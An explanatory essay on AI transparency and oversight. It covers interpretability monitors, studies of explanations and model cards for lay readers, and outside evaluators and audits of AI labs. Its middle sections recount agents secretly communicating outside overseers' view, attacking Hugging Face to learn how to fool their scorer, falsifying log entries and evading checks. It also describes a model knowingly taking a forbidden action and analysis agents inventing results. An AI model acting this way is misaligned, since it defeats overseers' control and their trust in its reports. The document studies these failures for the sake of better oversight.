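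A monitor built on internal signals has the same weakness. Suppose a company finds a feature that is active when its model deceives people, and monitors it during use. If the feature is inactive, the model is not deceiving anyone through that mechanism, but it could be doing so through another that nobody has found. If the company then relaxed its other checks, it would be less safe than before it discovered the feature. Barez and colleagues list the risks of using these methods for safety, and the first is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. They propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, which different teams now judge by different standards, and they treat work on a model's internals as a complement to tests of its behaviour.

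### Recognising a transgression

Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour alone cannot distinguish between two explanations. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or it may have recognised that the action was forbidden and taken it anyway. The transcript can look the same in both cases. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports internal evidence that the model recognised an action as transgressive while taking it.

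This finding makes an innocent mistake less likely. Clearer instructions might be enough if the model had misunderstood its permission, but if it recognised the transgression, it already had that information and the company needs to change how the model acts on it. The finding also reflects badly on the product, so Anthropic had little reason to invent it.

A signal inside the network is stronger evidence of a knowing violation if it rarely appears when a model has done nothing wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, it appears in 80% of knowing violations and 10% of honest mistakes. Its presence then favours a knowing violation by a ratio of 8 to 1. But the signal might also respond to conversations that merely discuss rules and permissions. If that made it appear in 60% of honest mistakes, the ratio would fall to about 1.3 to 1. Researchers can estimate the real percentages by taking the same readings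 while a model does permitted things in similar conversations.

The finding does not establish that the recognition influenced the action. The model might have acted the same way without it, and researchers would have to suppress the signal and repeat the episode to find out. The finding also does not establish that the model wanted to do harm or felt anything like guilt. One episode cannot show how often this happens, and the absence of the signal in other episodes would not prove that the model did nothing wrong in them, since it may represent some transgressions in ways nobody has identified. Outsiders could run these checks themselves on a model with open weights, such as Qwen, but for Fable 5 they depend on Anthropic to run them or to give somebody else access.

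## How non-experts respond to disclosures and explanations

Most people will never look inside a neural network or read a 319-page system card. They see a reason beside an answer, a short label or a news article, and it helps them only if it improves what they believe or do. Researchers measure this in four ways that are easy to confuse. For example, a forager might use an app that identifies mushrooms and explains its answers. She feels informed if the explanations make sense to her. She understands the app if she can predict what it will answer or where it will go wrong. She trusts it if she has confidence in it. She relies on it well if she accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, and of the four, only this keeps her from eating a poisonous mushroom.

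*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence and reliance as practical dependence. A questionnaire can measure trust and the feeling of being informed. To measure understanding, researchers need questions with right answers, and to measure good reliance, they need cases in which the AI is wrong.

### Explanations beside an answer

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 people ten loan applications each. Participants judged whether each applicant was creditworthy, saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore the reasons for it, either on a dashboard with five explanation tools or by asking for the same explanations in a chat. In one version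 of the chat, GPT-4 wrote the replies.

People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice did. But they were worse at rejecting bad advice. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people with no explanation kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for people with the dashboard and 11% for people with the GPT-4 chat. Explanations also seemed to make people more willing to accept good advice, though the difference was significant only for one of the scripted chats. Overall accuracy was 62% without explanations and between 63% and 67% with them, which was not a significant change. Anyone who accepted all of the AI's advice would have beaten every group's average. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 minutes for people who saw only the advice.

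The paper's tests do not support its abstract's claim that the chat improved understanding. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations at naming the factors that most influenced the AI's output. Even that result is doubtful, because He and colleagues took the correct ranking from SHAP, one of the scoring methods that Bilodeau and colleagues found unreliable as a guide to how a model behaves.

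In two other experiments, explanations also did not make people more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of hard questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence still rose. They had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by copying its answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely on an AI's predictions more often, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed.

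An explanation can improve understanding without improving decisions. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs with the help of an AI that got seven of them right. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw the parts of the photograph that had influenced it, two similar photographs from its training data, or both. None of these explanations improved decisions, and final accuracy was 66.9% without an explanation and between 63.4% and 65.5% with one. People who saw similar photographs were more likely to switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

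In the second half of the experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw similar photographs predicted its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighted features. Their better predictions did not help them notice that the AI was wrong. Casolin and colleagues doubt that the task measured whether people knew why the AI had given its answer.

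### When an explanation helps

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score, and half of them also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had detected a possible defect. Workers with heatmaps were better at accepting correct predictions and at overruling wrong ones, and they took no longer. Of these workers, 73.1% outperformed the AI alone. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with heatmaps were also more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

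| Task | Accuracy of the AI alone | People's accuracy, without and with explanations | Wrong advice rejected, without and with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (He and colleagues) | 70% | 62%, 63–67% | 57%, 11–29% |
| Birds (Casolin and colleagues) | 58% | 67%, 63–66% | 89%, 73–84% |
| Circuit boards (Senoner and colleagues) | 96% | 89%, 96% | 86%, 97% |
| Chest X-rays (Senoner and colleagues) | 82% | 79%, 84% | 58%, 51% |

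The last column is not quite comparable across rows, because for loans and birds it covers only cases where the person's first answer was right. For circuit boards and X-rays, accuracy is the average of the scores on faulty and faultless images. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only five images in each of those two experiments, so their figures for rejecting wrong advice depend on very few images.

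The most plausible difference is that the factory heatmap let people check the answer. A worker could look at the marked spot, compare it with the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A participant who learns that income was the main factor in a loan decision knows how the AI reached its answer, but not whether the applicant will repay. The similar bird photographs had no species names, so they could make a wrong answer look well supported without giving people a way to test it. A heatmap on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but even an expert can find a faint shadow hard to interpret.

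Work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, as summarised by Casolin and colleagues, fits this account. They treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a mistake. In five studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used explanations more when they were paid more for accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also links the usefulness of explanations to checking, and concludes that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

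The workers' expertise may also have contributed to the factory result, although heatmaps still raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with laypeople recruited online, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The AI's accuracy matters too, because an explanation that merely persuades people to follow the AI will improve their results if the AI is usually better than they are. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 60 of them. If the person accepts the AI's answer on 30 of these at random, she gains about 18 right answers and loses 12, a net gain of 6. If a persuasive explanation leads her to accept 60 at random, the net gain is 12, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were right on only 40 of the disagreements, the same explanation would double her net loss from 6 to 12.

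This may be why older experiments were so encouraging. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), most of them used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised. In the paper's own experiments, where people and the AI had similar ability, explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence in its answer. Persuasion could also account for much of the radiologists' improvement, since they became more willing to follow both correct and incorrect predictions, but it cannot explain the factory workers' success in overruling mistakes.

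*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis by Haag covering 4,589 participants, found that people generally did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but that the explanations added little beyond the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies. This is consistent with the argument about checking, because the same type of explanation, such as a heatmap, can make an answer easy to check in one task and not in another.

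People also have to want to check what an AI tells them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use an AI's explanation, the underlying evidence, or both. Those who used the explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence tended to report relying on it less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led people to the evidence rather than the reverse. The relationship was weak (reported reliance accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often people used explanations), but it gives designers reason to doubt that trusting users will follow links to sources.

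### Cards and labels for lay readers

There is less evidence about documents than about explanations of single answers, and most of it measures what readers like. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts short and long versions of an AI model card. Readers rated the long cards less understandable, but rated the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short ones. Both ratings are opinions, and a reader can find a short card clear because it leaves out the difficult parts, or trust a long one because its length suggests diligence.

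Bogucka and colleagues came closer to testing whether readers could use a document. They designed a one-page card describing an AI system's purpose, data, benefits and risks, and compared it with a longer report covering the same kinds of information. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 people chosen to resemble the American population. Each participant used the card for one invented supermarket system and the report for another, and wrote an email supporting or opposing each system. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the participant had used for each.

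Emails by members of the public averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report. The experts improved even more. Members of the public also finished about a minute sooner with the card, and 70% preferred it. This is good evidence that the card helped people write a specific, well-supported email, but weaker evidence that they understood the system. The grading rewarded emails that mentioned risks, data, benefits and remedies, which are the card's headings, so a participant could score well by copying a line from each section. The researchers did not ask questions with right answers, such as whose data the system keeps.

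Interviews can uncover misreadings. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people colour-coded AI labels modelled on the energy labels on European washing machines. Most liked the labels, but one person thought "robustness", which here meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs, meant that the model seldom made things up. Several could not tell how the label combined its measurements into an overall grade, and some did not notice that the icons were colour-coded until they saw a second label. All 16 had some knowledge of AI and most had built or trained models, so people new to AI would probably have been more confused.

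The labels also seemed to affect what people cared about. When the interviewees discussed their needs in general, they talked mostly about how well AI worked. When they were shown a label that included energy use, they mentioned resource consumption as often as accuracy. Whoever chooses the items on a label therefore has some influence over how readers judge the product, even if every item is correct.

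### What reading and listening change

Critics of AI coverage often object to language that treats software as a person because they think it gives readers an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans. They randomly assigned most of the participants to read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of each text used human-like language, such as describing how models "think", and the other covered the same material in mechanical terms. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

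The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Because people were randomly assigned to one version of the wording, anything else that changed their answers between the two surveys should have affected both groups alike. The experiment cannot rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of headlines.

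Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they had a markedly worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. These readers also reported less faith in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after reading. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles made readers more worried about losing control of AI. The content of a text seems to matter more than whether it describes a model as thinking.

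*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes on the danger that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised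 theirs, and two lowered it.

The survey had no control group, but it is hard to think of anything except the event that would have moved so many answers in the same direction in about an hour. Nobody can tell which part of the event caused the change. The arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 relative to the hypothesis that upward and downward changes were equally likely, but social pressure would produce the same ratio. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93% of those surveyed already thought the risk should be a global priority. Without a later survey, it is unclear whether the change lasted. The demonstrations for lawmakers also leave this question open.

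Neither experiment measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate. A rise from 50.5% to 56.9% is an improvement only if the true risk is high, which is disputed. To test whether a text informs people, researchers have to ask questions with known answers.

### When the discloser has something to gain

Readers of a company's safety claims may expect to correct for its commercial interest once they know about it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment that gives reason to doubt that they will correct enough. Participants saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated their value with suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. One group of participants learned that their adviser benefited from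 high estimates.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 without disclosure of this incentive and about $24 with it. Participants' estimates in the three groups averaged about $14, $17 and $18. Disclosure raised the advice by about $4, but participants increased their discount by less than $3, and they earned less than participants who had not been told about the conflict. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

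The same researchers found the pattern again in 2011 with estimates of house prices, but it is not universal. In experiments published in 2019, Sunita Sah found that disclosing a conflict of interest made advice less biased where professional norms required advisers to put their clients first. A company with a legal department and a reputation to protect might behave differently from these individual advisers. But a reader who learns that an AI developer tested its own product faces the same difficulty as the listeners, with a reason to discount the result and no way to work out by how much.

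### Writing for these readers

The experiments support giving people something they can check, such as the place in a document that backs up a summary, rather than a fluent account of how the AI reached its answer. Where checking is impossible, displaying the AI's confidence is an easy alternative, provided the AI is right more often when it is more confident. He and colleagues also cite experiments in which people over-relied on AI less after a tutorial on its limitations or when they had to think before using its advice. Their own attempt to steer the chat towards each participant's reasons made no significant difference, so designers should not assume that every prompt to reflect will work.

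For documents, a short card that links to the full report seems sensible. The card should explain terms such as "robustness" where they appear. Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". Designers should also test a card by asking readers what it says, because whether readers like a card is a poor measure of whether they understand it.

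None of these experiments used a real system card for a frontier model, and few others seem to. Researchers could start with an inexpensive study that gives a few hundred people a summary of the biology chapter of the Fable 5 card. They could then ask whether Anthropic had concluded that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon (it had not), and how sure the company was of what it did conclude.

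## Outside evaluators and investigations

People who cannot check a company's claims themselves can rely on an outside evaluator who has checked them. The evaluator usually has more expertise than the reader, may see material that the company won't publish, and has less to lose from a bad result than the company does. A favourable finding is therefore better evidence from an outsider than from the company, provided the outsider could have found a problem and told the public about it.

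Suppose an evaluator detects the problem in 60% of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. All of the safe systems and 40% of the dangerous ones get a clean report, so a clean report is 2.5 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. If the company can secretly delete bad findings, and does so half the time, 70% of the dangerous systems get a clean report and the ratio falls to about 1.4. If the evaluator is allowed to tell readers that the company deleted something important, the ratio for a clean report without that warning returns to 2.5. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why evaluators care so much about the right to mention redactions.

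### The terms of an evaluation

The value of an outside check depends largely on its scope, the evaluator's access to systems and staff, the time available, who pays, and whether the evaluator has the right to publish.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which cheating made the time horizon so hard to measure, was fairly narrow. METR concentrated on what the model could do rather than on whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire, and told it about some internal incidents.

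OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published note. Both sides understood informally that this review would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers have only METR's word that OpenAI did not use this right, and that word does not cover future evaluations. Still, METR would hardly have drawn attention to the right if it wanted to hide that OpenAI had used it.

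The limits on access also mattered. The model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had caught and reported some of it. METR took this as a sign that the company would also catch something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. It added that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems. OpenAI later revealed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, the month before the evaluation. METR's note does not mention the boards, and a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI knew about them in June.

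### Accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. At the end of the month OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which also refers to OpenAI's earlier statements, so readers can compare the accounts.

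OpenAI's notice presented the events as a security incident during a model evaluation. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. In a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, OpenAI described a longer episode, from the message boards in May to break-ins at its own systems that continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

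OpenAI's own report, written in August, drew partly on the outsiders' work, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking the claims in it or in the Black Hat talk.

The outside investigation added detail about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

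Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. (The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its tasks.) These agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They spent much of their effort evading a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

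### What the investigators could and could not examine

The agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the later break-ins at its own systems.

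The question about a wider pattern came up again in November, when California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, but the state can pursue its questions in court without the company's agreement.

OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Because of that selection, the investigators could not tell from the sample what share of the agents had taken part. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set, bringing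 the total to about 1,300.

The extra time and data led Wijk and colleagues to revise their report heavily. Until the third visit, for example, they thought the name of a leading agent was the name of a project phase. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't question the main model or search the company's systems themselves.

The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The company could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the public report paraphrases some passages that the private version quoted. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

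### Altered logs and unreliable analysts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified, although investigators normally treat such logs as a record of what happened. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

More skilful tampering would be harder to find, and the investigators could not rule it out. They thought it unlikely because they would have expected to see some cases between the crude experiments and a perfect forgery. This is reasonable, but it assumes that agents would have improved their methods in steps that left traces.

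They also checked the message board against the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had left out a large group of agents. It does less to rule out tampering, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, which could have let them alter it.

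Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of words and word fragments. The investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reviewed a case in which an agent had disguised a malicious submission to Hugging Face as harmless, but the review did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent look at the case, and it suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents had approved the action.

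The analysis agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice them lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. The 70,000 messages are strong evidence that the attacking agents communicated on a large scale, whoever summarises them, but the conclusion about why they attacked depends much more on which passages the analysts selected.

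### The critics and the investigators' reply

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the short visits and the reliance on AI, and concludes that the study was not complete. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article quotes a post by Greenblatt, one of the investigators, saying that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

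The investigators had made the same criticisms in their report. They agreed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but replied that people could not have worked through so much material in six days. Their reply answers the objection to using AI but not the objection to the six-day limit, which was up to OpenAI.

A footnote in the report raises a more serious doubt about independence. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but the admission shows that an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company, because the company decides whether to invite them again. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry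 about this.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo therefore proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees.

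In September the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to this, but negotiating the details was harder. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

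METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The statement "An outside evaluator reviewed the chapter" could therefore describe a review whose results the company can suppress.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents giving evaluators access as a substitute for publishing sensitive details of the company's safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compares this arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank does not choose its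 examiner.

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named its four assessors as METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Redactions in fixed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may freely talk to |
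| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee-like access", and these terms fall short of that. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to that in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. She argues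 that these conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The publication terms also differ. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found similar tendencies in another internal model, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

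Apollo Research may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes this condition and Apollo's right to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it is most restrictive when an employee contradicts the official account, which is when outsiders most need the information. Apollo's right to report refusals partly offsets this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

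thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He also quotes criticism from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. They had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and they think the new terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. Former employees may bear a grudge, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them. Either way, current employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

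Giving evaluators wide access does little for the public if the company then redacts the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises one of them, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

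Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. METR did list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement. (McCandlish says that this project was separate from the six embedded evaluators.)

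### The September pledge and the levels of assurance

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia among the signatories. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models for four layers of control:

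- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

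The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer with six people who have free access to its offices, or with a consultant who spends a week reading documents the company selected. Its announcement that an outsider had assessed its controls would read the same in either case.

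*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance in January. It defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust from the company and examines more for itself. Publishing the level of each audit would let readers see this difference.

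AI Assurance Level 1 was the highest level reached in practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol roughly fits this description, since METR drew on scores and incident reports from OpenAI.

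Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's position inside Anthropic seems to be a move towards this level. OpenAI's four projects are deep in places but cover separate parts of the company's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined companies rather than individual models, although the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

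Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The Hugging Face investigation fell far short of that because it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but a careful deception would not have left any.

Brundage and colleagues also set out conditions for independence. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for the most lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Its many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if auditing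 spread, but its description of the levels is still useful.

The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A company may change its models or software within days, so an accurate report on a model in June may not apply to the agents the company runs in July.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent, thorough and public evaluation can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders reported problems. It covered 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

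Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

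The 86% figure is better read as the share of serious findings for which an outsider cannot tell from public statements whether the company did anything specific about the problem. It may overstate how many findings companies ignored, because a developer that read a report and quietly retrained its model would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about repairs, including not wanting to advertise a weakness. An evaluator could sometimes find out by repeating the test on the company's next model, though an improved result might have another cause.

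Governments seldom acted either. The researchers documented that 40 of the 211 adverse findings were used in policy in some way, and only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center study compares this with food, medicines, energy, transport and finance, where established bodies oversee companies. It recommends formal procedures for AI that would require companies to respond to a finding and somebody to verify the repair.

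## How to tell transparency from reassurance

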